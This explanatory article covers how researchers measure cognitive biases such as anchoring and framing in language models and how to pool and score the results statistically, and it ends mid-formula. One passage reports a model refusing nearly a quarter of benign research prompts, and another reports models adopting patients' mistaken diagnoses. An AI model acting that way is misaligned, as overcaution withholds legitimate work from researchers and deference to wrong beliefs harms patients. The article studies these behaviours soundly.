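# Measuring cognitive bias in large language models and pooling the results

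## Cognitive biases and why language models are tested for them

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not affect it. Psychologists have documented such shifts in experiments on people since the 1970s. Since about 2022, researchers have run the same kind of experiment on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They change one detail in a question, which should not affect the answer, and measure how much the answer changes.

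In this definition, "systematic" means that the shift has a predictable direction. Someone who guesses too high one day and too low the next is inaccurate, but not biased in this sense. "Should not affect it" requires a standard, so the result is meaningless until the experimenter has said which feature is irrelevant and why.

### Anchoring, framing and sunk cost

Anchoring is the tendency of a starting number to pull a later estimate toward it. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number it showed. They then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. The number on the wheel is the irrelevant feature, since a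 spin carries no information about the United Nations. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Framing is a change in preference caused by describing the same options in different words. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72% chose the first. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. In that version, 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would; only 22% chose the first. Saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400, so the wording should not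 affect the choice.

The sunk cost effect is a greater willingness to continue something after spending money, time or effort on it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine that they ran an airline company and that a competitor had brought out a better version of the radar-evading plane they had in mind. When the company had already put $10 million into the project and finished 90% of it, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds. When it had spent nothing, 10 of 60 said they would put $1 million into the idea. The earlier spending is the irrelevant feature, because the money is gone either way and only future costs and benefits should count.

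That last comparison also shows how hard it is to change one thing at a time. People might reasonably have refused because they expected a plane developed for $1 million to be worse. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and ran the second version again with $10 million in place of $1 million. Again, 10 of 60 people said yes. The rerun also raised the amount of new spending, so neither comparison is perfect alone, but together they make past spending by far the most likely cause of the difference.

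All three effects hold up in people. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), repeated them with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, using a question about a football ticket for sunk cost. They measured each effect as Cohen's d, which for two group averages is the difference between them divided by the spread of individual answers. The effect was small for sunk cost (0.27), larger for framing (0.60) and very large for the four anchoring questions (1.17 to 2.42).

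A paradigm is a standard experimental set-up for one bias, such as describing the same choice in terms of gains or losses. An item is one concrete scenario that puts the paradigm into words. The disease problem is one item in the framing paradigm, and a problem about saving or losing jobs at a factory would be another.

### What a researcher sends to a model

A language model continues a piece of text called the prompt. It works in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token in its *Glossary*. For each prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A call is one request and its answer.

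A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most probable token, and at a higher one it picks less probable tokens more often. Experimenters often set the temperature to 0, hoping for repeatable answers, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Some researchers avoid the problem by reading the probabilities directly. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-3, recording how much probability the model gave to the correct answer relative to the other relevant answers.

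To test for a bias, the researcher writes two versions of an item. The treatment prompt includes the feature expected to cause the bias, and the control prompt leaves it out. For anchoring, the control might simply ask for an estimate, while the treatment might mention a number first. Every version of a framing item has to use some frame, so one frame has to serve as the control for the other. The researcher then turns the shift between the two answers into a score.

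Models also differ in their training. Developers first train a base model to predict what comes next in a large body of text. It continues text well but often answers questions badly. Further training on examples of good responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative outputs and the developers train the model to favour outputs like the higher-ranked ones. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. A report that "ChatGPT shows anchoring" is therefore incomplete unless it names the version and the settings.

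### The first experiments, 2022 to 2024

The early results concern models that are now obsolete, but they are useful as history. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022; published in a journal in 2023) gave GPT-3 twelve written problems from psychology, mostly classics. It answered six correctly and made the typical human mistake on the other six. One problem described Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active. GPT-3 rated it more likely that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

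Binz and Schulz also tested GPT-3 on pairs of gambles and found three of the six biases, including framing, that Kahneman and Tversky had identified with such pairs. When they made small changes to the written problems, GPT-3's answers no longer resembled people's. In one problem, 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green, so none were black. Asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%.

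*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested ten OpenAI models and human participants on 150 new puzzles in the style of the cognitive reflection test, where the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. The earliest and smallest models gave that answer less than 5% of the time, mostly because they failed to make sense of the question. A late version of GPT-3 gave it 80% of the time, compared with 55% for people. The rate then fell to 15% for ChatGPT-3.5 and zero for ChatGPT-4.

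Hagendorff and colleagues did not test sunk cost, anchoring or framing, so their results do not show that models no longer had human biases by 2023. A reflection puzzle has one correct answer, which a capable model can calculate, but a sunk-cost question, such as whether to abandon a half-built plane, is a different sort of problem.

Both of these studies tested only one company's models. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) compared seven models from four companies on twelve tasks, giving each model each task ten times. The same model often solved a task on one call and reasoned illogically on another. Later benchmarks tested many models for many biases in a single design. By March 2026 the subject had its own conference tutorial, *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models* (Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues, 2026),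 which compared the methodological assumptions that psychologists and computer scientists bring to it.

### Two reasons for testing

The practical reason for testing models is that people ask them for advice on decisions, and their questions are full of details that should not affect the answer. A manager who asks whether to continue a failing project will probably mention how much it has cost so far. A patient may describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, depending on which one they read. If such details change the recommendation, its quality depends on how the question happened to be phrased. The problem is worse at scale because one model may bias its advice in the same direction for everyone who phrases a question the same way, whereas human advisers differ from one another.

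The scientific reason for testing is that models learn from human writing and may reproduce human patterns of judgment. For example, *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025) put its questionnaire to ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, with 240 requests to each, and found the same preference for deliberation over intuition as in its human participants. The models' average ratings differed from the human ones by about half a point on an eleven-point scale. The paper attributes the models' preference to how common it is in the text they learned from. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (2026) points out that models may also pick up human patterns of judgment from human annotations.

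Shaki and colleagues ask whether models imitate such effects or reinvent them, and imitation may not explain all of them. People compare two numbers faster when the numbers are far apart, and GPT-3 gave the correct answer a higher probability for such pairs. Copying seems a poor explanation here, because written text probably compares neighbouring numbers more often than distant ones. They speculate that the model may have something like the "mental number line" that psychologists propose for people, and they call for a count of how often comparisons of near and distant numbers occur online.

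### Producing the pattern and having the bias

The claim that a model produces the response pattern of a bias is easily confused with the claim that it has the bias. The pattern might be higher estimates after a high number than after a low one. Having the bias means at least that the model has a stable tendency, which would appear again with new items and new wordings. People often also mean that the tendency comes from a process like the human one. A single instance of the pattern is evidence for the bias, but weak evidence.

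One difficulty is that a model may have seen the experiment and its published results during training. Binz and Schulz raise this possibility about their own written problems. They cite the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was reacting to the people watching.

A second problem is that the supposedly irrelevant feature may be informative. Tversky and Kahneman spun their wheel in full view, so participants had no reason to take the number as a hint. But people usually include a number in a prompt because they think it is relevant, so an answer that moves towards it may reflect a sensible reading of the question. An anchoring item for a model has to make it explicit that the number is irrelevant. Otherwise, even a large shift is weak evidence of bias.

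Language models also make errors that differ from the ones people make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi sorted wrong answers by whether they matched the mistake people make on the same task. About 22% of all GPT-3.5 answers showed the human mistake, and another 44% were wrong in some other way. A study that scored answers only as right or wrong would have counted both groups as evidence of bias.

The absence of the pattern is ambiguous too. A model may show no anchoring effect when asked what share of United Nations members are African because it has learned the answer. To avoid this problem, Shaki and colleagues asked GPT-3 to estimate the length of long random strings of symbols. A test designed for humans might also miss an ability or tendency in a model, a problem familiar from comparisons between species. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi acknowledge this but use human tests because, they argue,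 these models are meant to produce human-like language. That seems a good reason to study what models write, but it does not justify conclusions about how they produce it. Hagendorff and colleagues say explicitly that they use words like "intuition" for convenience and do not mean to equate model and human cognition.

How much this matters depends on the reason for testing. The manager with the failing project gets bad advice whatever process produces it, so evidence of the pattern is enough for practical purposes, provided it appears in the kinds of prompts people really write. A psychologist who hopes to learn about human judgment from a model needs the second claim to hold in its stronger form.

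### Why single experiments disagree

Early studies disagreed about whether language models show anchoring. Jones and Steinhardt reported the effect in 2022, but Shaki and colleagues could not replicate it using their own task, in which the model estimated the length of a string. They ran four versions with 840 queries each. Two versions placed an unrelated small or large number before the question, and the average estimate barely changed. It was 41.5 after a small number and 41.3 after a large one in the first version, and 41.1 and 39.9 in the second. The other two versions showed the model other strings with their lengths. Larger anchors lowered the average estimate in both, from 45.8 to 42.0 and from 48.9 to 46.3, which is the opposite of anchoring. Because the task was new, these results may reflect how the model handles string lengths more than whether it is prone to anchoring.

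Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, a 2026 comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian, found a pattern resembling this bias only for ChatGPT in Russian. Earlier studies had suggested a broader effect.

Some of this disagreement is real, because models, items and languages differ, but chance can produce more of it than one might expect. When Klein and colleagues repeated the sunk cost experiment in 36 samples, the results varied no more than sampling error would produce, and the combined estimate was clearly above zero, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.34. Yet only half of the samples gave a statistically significant result, because most were too small to detect such a small effect reliably. Counting significant results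 would therefore have made the evidence look split.

Pooling means taking a weighted average of the effects from several studies. It can reveal an effect that the individual studies are too small to detect, and the accompanying statistics indicate whether the studies differ by more than chance would explain. Klein and colleagues used a standardised procedure at every site, but the experiments on language models differ in model, item and measure at once, so checking for real differences between studies matters at least as much as the average.

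## Turning a pair of prompts into a bias score

To report that a model has an anchoring score of 0.4, researchers have to choose a paradigm, write the items, collect answers, extract a number from each answer and decide what to divide by. Each choice can change the score. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) took all these steps in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, testing 20 models for 30 biases with 30,000 pairs of prompts. Other researchers have since reused their items, so the paper's choices affect later studies too.

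### Choosing a paradigm and writing items

Malberg and colleagues wanted biases that matter to managers. They started from an infographic that lists 188 biases, counted the Google Scholar results that mention each one in a management context, and took the most frequent. They dropped three that they did not know how to test in a language model, such as the placebo effect, and two that duplicated others. The final 30 are popular research topics in management rather than a representative sample of biases, so an average across them is hard to interpret.

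The name of a bias does not determine how to test for it. Escalation of commitment, for example, is closely related to sunk cost, but the benchmark tests for it by varying who was responsible for a decision, not how much money was already spent. The prompt describes a past decision that now looks wrong and asks how willing the model is to change it. In one version, the model made the decision, and in the other, somebody else did. A model could easily respond to responsibility but not to past spending, which was the subject of Arkes and Blumer's airline question, or the reverse.

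For each bias, the team wrote a pair of templates with gaps, which OpenAI's GPT-4o filled to suit a scenario. In the anchoring templates, a manager chooses how much of a resource to allocate from eleven options, from 0% to 100%. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage. In one item, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company sets the budget for promoting a new service package, and the anchor is 87%. Wording shared by both versions was generated once and copied, so only the anchoring question differs. There are 30,000 tests in total, five for each combination of 30 biases and 200 scenarios.

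The team read 300 of the finished tests and found three with flaws that might affect the result. That is a low rate, but they read only ten tests per bias, too few to notice if the flaws were concentrated in the tests for one bias.

A random number generator produced the 87, but this isn't stated in the prompt. The model could treat the number as a hint, so even a high score on this item is weak evidence of bias.

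Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. Like framing, it has no neutral version to use as a control. The benchmark instead compares a model's answers to two versions of a prompt, which offer the same two options but label a different one as the current arrangement. A model that chooses on the merits will pick the same option both times, while a model with status quo bias will switch to whichever option has the label.

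### Collecting and reading the answers

Malberg and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and collected one answer to each version of each test, a total of 1.2 million decisions across the 20 models. They reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests because models often favour an option for its position in the list. They paid model providers $793.55 for the whole project.

Other studies use fewer items and more calls per item. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) takes 30 items from the same benchmark and runs each version ten times on each model at a temperature of 1. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 anchoring questions written for the study, with 100 calls for each version. Repeated calls show how much the answer to a particular item varies, while many items with one call each give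 a broader picture of the paradigm.

Researchers can also skip sampling and read the model's probabilities, as Shaki and colleagues did. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) compares the probabilities a model assigns to different numbers after a low anchor and after a high one. It multiplies each number by its probability and adds up the results to get an expected answer, then records whether this rises, falls or stays the same. The approach suits models that answer immediately. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities at the end depend on the reasoning it happened to produce.

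Sampled answers are text, and a program has to convert them into numbers, a step called parsing. Malberg and colleagues let the model reason freely and choose an option. They then sent its answer back to the same model, told it to reply with only the option number, and used a search pattern to extract that number. If the second call found no choice, they counted the test as a failure. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model they tested, failed to choose in 33% of tests.

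Parsing errors are a particular risk in anchoring experiments because the prompts are full of numbers. If a model repeats the anchor before answering and the program records that number, the result looks like perfect anchoring. To prevent this, Kraishan's program accepted only numbers within the range of the options, but a range check can miss some errors. On the eleven-option scale, option 2 means 10% and option 10 means 90%, so a model that replies "10" when it means 10% appears to have chosen nearly the maximum. Alibaba's Qwen3-Instruct did give a raw quantity in place of an option number in 7.2% of its answers, mostly on anchoring items, and Kraishan excluded those answers.

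### The signed bias score

Once the answers are numbers, the simplest score is the shift from control to treatment as a share of the largest shift the scale allows. Kraishan defines it as

s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of points on the scale. The factor k is +1 if the human bias would raise the answer and −1 if it would lower it. Suppose the control answers average 3.2 on a seven-point scale, the treatment answers average 4.1, and the human bias would raise the answer. The score is then 0.9 / 6, or 0.15. With the same answers and a bias that lowers the answer in people, it would be −0.15. A score of 1 would mean that the treatment moved every answer from one end of the scale to the other. The bias magnitude is the same number without its sign.

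Malberg and colleagues use a different denominator. In its most common form, their score is the control answer minus the treatment answer, multiplied by k and divided by the larger of the two answers. The same shift therefore counts for more at the bottom of the scale. The difference between answers of 1 and 2 gives 0.5, while the difference between 6 and 7 gives 0.14. Dividing by the range gives 0.17 in both cases. A score of 0.4 can therefore reflect a different shift in the benchmark than in Kraishan's formula, even on the same items.

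Most biases were positive on the benchmark's own measure, meaning they went in the human direction. Anchoring averaged 0.41 across the 20 models and ranged from −0.05 for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. (The paper prints an average of 0.39, apparently because its averages include a baseline that picks options at random.) An individual test would score 0.4 if the two answers were 3 and 5. Only two biases were strongly negative on average: status quo bias and the disposition effect, which is the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it.

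The sign of a bias score needs checking as carefully as its size. Kraishan tested seven newer models and found an average framing score of −0.34, compared with about +0.41 in the benchmark. Every model's score was negative. Kraishan suggests that heavy training on human preferences may have pushed newer models past neutrality, to the opposite of the human pattern. The negative scores could also come from a change in the order of subtraction. The control version of these framing items uses the positive description, and the treatment version uses the negative one, which people rate lower. Malberg and colleagues subtract treatment from control, so an ordinary framing effect is positive when k is +1. Kraishan takes k from the benchmark but subtracts control from treatment. If Kraishan used k unchanged in the new formula, an ordinary framing effect would come out negative.

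Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, and the analysis code may well correct for the difference. Until someone checks whether it does, the reversal is poor evidence that newer models respond to framing in the opposite way from people. The magnitudes would be the same either way.

Neither formula accounts for how much the answers vary from call to call, unlike standardised effect sizes such as the Cohen's d that Klein and colleagues reported for people.

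### The anchoring index

Many anchoring questions ask for a free estimate, such as the number of fjords in Norway, so there is no scale to divide by. The usual solution is an index from *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995). Researchers give one group a low anchor and another group a high one, then divide the distance between the groups' median answers by the distance between the anchors. If the anchors are 100 and 900 and the median answers are 300 and 700, the index is 400 / 800, or 0.5. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the medians were as far apart as the anchors.

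The index depends on where the researcher puts the anchors. If the high anchor in this example were 1,700 and the medians stayed the same, the index would fall to 0.25. To make the anchors comparably extreme on every question, Jacowitz and Kahneman first asked a separate group for estimates without any anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. This procedure is awkward with a language model because its answers without an anchor may be nearly identical from one call to the next. The two percentiles would then almost coincide, and the denominator of the index would be close to zero.

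Huang and colleagues applied the index to eleven models. The average ranged from 0.28 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B. To get these figures, they discarded the highest and lowest 15% of answers, capped extreme values of the index at 1, and took the absolute value because some questions had produced a negative index. They then counted a question as anchored if the difference between the groups was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. Because they had taken the absolute value, a question on which the high anchor lowered the answers could also count as anchored.

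Negative results may be too rare to change the overall result. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) checked the direction of 162 differences between answers to low and high hints, and only 11 ran against the hints. But reporting the sign takes no extra work, and readers cannot recover it from absolute values.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of plainly irrelevant numbers differently. For instance, they told the model that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then asked for the weight of a pelican. The score is the average percentage by which the answer differs from one given without the extra sentence, regardless of direction. Because sampled answers vary, even two calls with the same prompt would usually produce a score above zero. The researchers counted a question as anchored only if the difference was significant, which guards against this random variation in the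 count of anchored questions but not in the average score.

### Counting answers and measuring lost accuracy

Many studies report the share of answers that fit the bias. Knipper and colleagues, for example, found bias-consistent behaviour in 18 to 57% of cases, according to Kraishan's summary. This share is easy to understand, but it does not measure how far the answers moved. For example, two models could answer the same ten items on a seven-point scale, with the treatment moving six of the first model's answers by one point each and one of the second model's answers by six points. The average signed score would be 0.1 for both, but the share of biased answers would be 60% for the first model and 10% for the second.

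If the questions have correct answers, researchers can also measure how much the biased prompt lowers accuracy. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) did this with 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam dataset. GPT-4o-mini played a patient and described each case to the tested model over three rounds of conversation. In the standard version, the patient gave a full and balanced account. In the biased version, the patient favoured a particular wrong answer and emphasised whatever supported it. The tested model then chose from four options.

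They report the decline in accuracy from standard to biased consultations and the proportion of errors in biased consultations that match the patient's mistaken belief. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 39.0 percentage points, from 64.0% to 25.0%, and 81.0% of its errors matched the patient's belief. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 7.0 points, from 72.8% to 65.8%, and 46.7% of its errors matched the belief.

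Multiplying the error rate by this proportion gives the share of all answers that repeated the patient's mistake, which was about 61% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 16% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both figures are well above the corresponding drop in accuracy, because the model would have answered some of these questions wrong anyway, and the patient only changed which mistake it made.

The two metrics were closely correlated across the six models (r = 0.97), but neither can be calculated from the other. If a model made as many errors as before but they all matched the patient's preferred answer, its accuracy decline would be zero and its proportion of matching errors would be 100%. Neither metric can be converted into a signed score, because diagnoses have no order and an answer cannot move halfway towards a diagnosis.

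Zuo and colleagues compare the proportion of matching errors with a baseline of one third, reasoning that a random error would land on each of the three wrong options equally often. This baseline is probably too low. They chose the patient's belief by asking GPT-4o-mini which wrong option was the most plausible, and models presumably pick plausible wrong options more often even when nobody suggests them. A better baseline would be how often errors in the standard consultations landed on the same option. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 81.0% is too high to be explained by a preference for plausible options alone, but that preference might explain much of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 46.7%.

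The choice of metric also affects how well a remedy seems to work. Lowering the temperature did not help, and the most consistent of three cautionary prompts raised accuracy in biased consultations by only 2.5 to 5.5 points. When Zuo and colleagues let each model hold the conversation but passed the transcript to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the diagnosis, accuracy in biased consultations rose by 9.7 to 38.7 points for five of the six models. They describe this as recovering the accuracy lost to bias, and calculate a recovery of 138.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

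A recovery of more than 100% is a sign that the calculation includes more than resistance to bias. o1-mini is better at medical questions in general, and it raised accuracy in the standard consultations too. To isolate that resistance, one has to compare standard and biased consultations under the same arrangement, as in the last column below.

| Model holding the conversation | Standard accuracy | Biased accuracy | Decline | Decline with o1-mini diagnosing |
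|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | 12.5 |

By this measure, the arrangement roughly halves the decline for most of the weaker models, hardly changes it for Gemini 1.5 Pro and increases it for GPT-4o. When o1-mini held the conversation itself, its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to happen during the conversation, before the diagnosis.

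Researchers sometimes compare results from different metrics even when they know they shouldn't. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four groups of biases, using a different metric for each group. For the group that used the benchmark's items, they report average shifts of −2.7 to −7.7 percentage points and a "bias rate" of 19.8%. These figures differ so much partly because opposite shifts cancel in an average but not in a rate, which counts cases. The researchers warn that magnitudes are not comparable across groups. They still rank the groups from most to least biased and suggest that the ranking reflects the models' architecture, although it might well change with other metrics.

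### What averaging does to direction and noise

Suppose a model scores +0.4 on one item and −0.4 on another. Its average signed score is zero, while its average magnitude is 0.4. The signed average is the right measure of whether the model leans in the human direction, and here it does not. The magnitude is more useful for measuring whether irrelevant details change the model's answers, and here the answers change a lot. A study that reports only the signed average could make an erratic model look unbiased.

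Magnitude has its own drawback, since random variation always increases it. If the treatment has no effect, an item's score differs from zero only by chance, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. Positive and negative errors cancel in the signed average, but they all count as positive in the magnitude. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected magnitude is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. With a standard error of 0.10, an unbiased model would have an average magnitude of about 0.08.

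Making more calls per item reduces this problem by lowering the standard error, whereas adding items only makes the estimate of 0.08 more precise. If a researcher makes ten calls for each version and the answers have a standard deviation of one point on a seven-point scale, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.45 points, or 0.075 after dividing by 6. Chance alone then produces a magnitude of about 0.06. Kraishan's averages for the DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen models lie between 0.24 and 0.30, so noise on this scale could explain only a small part of them. The distortion also shrinks as the true effect grows. When the true shift equals one standard error, the expected magnitude is about 17% too high, and at two standard errors it is less than 1% too high.

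The random baseline in Malberg and colleagues' study shows how large the problem can become with single answers. As expected, its signed score was close to zero on every bias for which the paper gives a figure. But its average magnitude was 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the 20 real models, so judging bias by magnitude would make random choice look more biased than any of them. A small model that often answers haphazardly could likewise appear more biased than a large one that answers consistently. A simple precaution is to run the control prompt twice and score one run against the other. The resulting magnitude is noise, and only the excess over it can be due to the treatment.

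### Missing answers

All these scores leave out the calls that produced no usable answer. Such calls are rarely a random selection, so leaving them out can distort the scores. Llama 3.2 1B had one of the lowest average bias scores in the benchmark, but it also failed to choose an option in a third of the tests. Malberg and colleagues sensibly treat its low score as a sign of poor reasoning rather than resistance to bias. Huang and colleagues left out any anchoring question with fewer than 30 usable answers in a group, so their weaker models may have been scored on different questions from their stronger ones.

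Refusals can distort a comparison even within one model. In a test of favouritism, researchers assigned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B to one of two groups that differed only in which painter they liked, Klee or Kandinsky, and asked it to divide points between the groups. The model refused 23.8% of the time when the prompt named the psychological experiment. The refusal rate was 2.5% with a sentence that described the model as warm and cooperative, and 1.9% with one that described it as sceptical and independent-minded. The researchers nearly missed this because their program looked for refusals spelled with straight apostrophes. The model used curly ones, so the program recorded the refusals as parsing failures.

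Dropping refusals can make a persona seem to change a model's bias when it doesn't. Suppose the model would favour its own group in 40 of every 100 calls, with or without a persona. Without one, it refuses 24 calls. If it would have shown favouritism in all 24, then 16 of the remaining 76 answers show it, or 21%. If it would have shown favouritism in none of them, the figure is 40 of 76, or 53%. With a persona, it refuses only two calls, so the figure stays between 39% and 41%. The persona could therefore seem to nearly double the favouritism or reduce it by about a quarter.

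Researchers cannot tell from the remaining answers which of these happened, but they can report the refusal rate for each condition and calculate the result twice, counting every refusal first as favouritism and then as its absence. If 16 of 76 answers show favouritism and 24 are missing, the rate for all 100 calls is between 16% and 40%. For the persona condition, where 39 of 98 answers show favouritism and 2 are missing, it is between 39% and 41%. The two ranges overlap, so refusals alone could account for the whole difference.

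## How many independent observations an experiment contains

The replications by Klein and colleagues tested 6,344 different people, while Kraishan's 12,350 calls to language models repeatedly put the same 30 items to the same seven models. Ten calls with one anchoring item measure precisely how far that item moves a model, but they give very little information about how far another item would move it. The precision of a bias score therefore depends much more on the number of items, wordings and models than on the number of calls.

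### Calls, items, wordings and models

Two observations are independent if knowing one does not help to predict the other. The calls in an experiment are dependent at several levels. Answers to the same item resemble one another because they share a scenario and an anchor. Items can share wording, as all the tests of a given bias do in the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The items also all go to the same few models, so a model that is unusually easy to anchor raises the scores on every item.

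The models are related too. Kraishan's seven models come from four developers, and two are the same Claude model with and without thinking. Models from different developers are also trained on overlapping text and go through similar kinds of further training. If all seven show anchoring, the anchoring may well have a common cause.

The UK's AI Security Institute warns that current statistical practice often overlooks this structure. Researchers in other fields call this mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one subject as if they came from several subjects. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes the term from Hurlbert and concludes that the item is the right unit of analysis.

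Survey statisticians measure the cost of such repetition with Kish's design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of calls per item, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between items. If ρ is 0, calls on the same item are no more alike than calls on different items, so each call counts as one independent observation. If ρ is 1, all the calls on an item agree, so ten calls give no more information than one. Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

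*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated ρ at 0.59 to 0.95 for language models on a coding benchmark. By Kish's formula, ten runs of one coding problem gave as much information as 1.05 to 1.6 independent runs. Answers to a judgment question may vary more between calls than solutions to a coding problem, so bias researchers would do better to measure ρ in a pilot study than to use these values.

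### The variance of an average score

Once an experiment has several models as well as several items, a single correlation no longer describes it. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological measurement, gives each source of variation its own term. Suppose that M models answer I items R times each. One repeat consists of a control call and a treatment call, which together give one signed bias score. The variance of the average score is then

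σ²(model)/M + σ²(item)/I + σ²(model × item)/(M × I) + σ²(call)/(M × I × R)

and the standard error is its square root. Model variance exists because some models are more biased than others across all items, and item variance because some items produce a larger shift in all models. The model-by-item term covers combinations, such as a scenario that affects one model strongly and the others hardly at all. Call variance is the randomness of sampling. The number of repeats appears only in the last term, so extra repeats cannot reduce anything else.

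Kraishan's basic design for a single bias has seven models, five items and ten repeats. This example uses invented standard deviations of 0.05 for models, 0.15 for items, 0.10 for the model-by-item term and 0.20 for calls. The corresponding variance terms are 0.00036, 0.00450, 0.00029 and 0.00011. They add up to 0.00526, which gives a standard error of about 0.073. The item term makes up 86% of the variance.

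A researcher who treated the 350 scores as independent would add the four variances, divide the total of 0.075 by 350 and take the square root, which gives a standard error of about 0.015. An average score of 0.05 would then appear to be more than three standard errors from zero, but with the correct standard error it is less than one away. In this example, the 350 scores estimate the average about as precisely as 14 independent scores would.

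The table shows what other designs would achieve with the same standard deviations.

| Models | Items | Repeats | Scores collected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 10 | 350 | 0.073 |
| 7 | 5 | 100 | 3,500 | 0.072 |
| 7 | 50 | 10 | 3,500 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 50 | 1 | 350 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.025 |

Making ten times as many calls on the same five items barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the original 350 scores over 50 items more than halves it with no extra calls, although someone has to write 45 more items. One repeat per item is enough only for a signed average. A bias magnitude needs more, because random variation inflates it.

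With only seven models, the standard error would still be 0.019 even if the number of items were unlimited. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar limit for benchmarks in which language models act as judges. If the judges disagree about which systems are better, only more judges will help, not more items.

Repeats also add little precision in real evaluations. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a 141-item safety benchmark that also relies on model judges. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the error by only another 5%.

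On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget for new questions first and then new wordings.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the call variance, but it can increase the variance between questions, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the call variance is 1/6. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so the call variance disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, which leaves the total unchanged. Repeating the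 questions would have averaged away the call variance at a temperature of 1, but it doesn't help at a temperature of 0, where only adding more questions can reduce the effect of the variance.

### Clustered errors, item-level tests and mixed models

A clustered standard error corrects for dependence within groups of scores. It starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same cluster:

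SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

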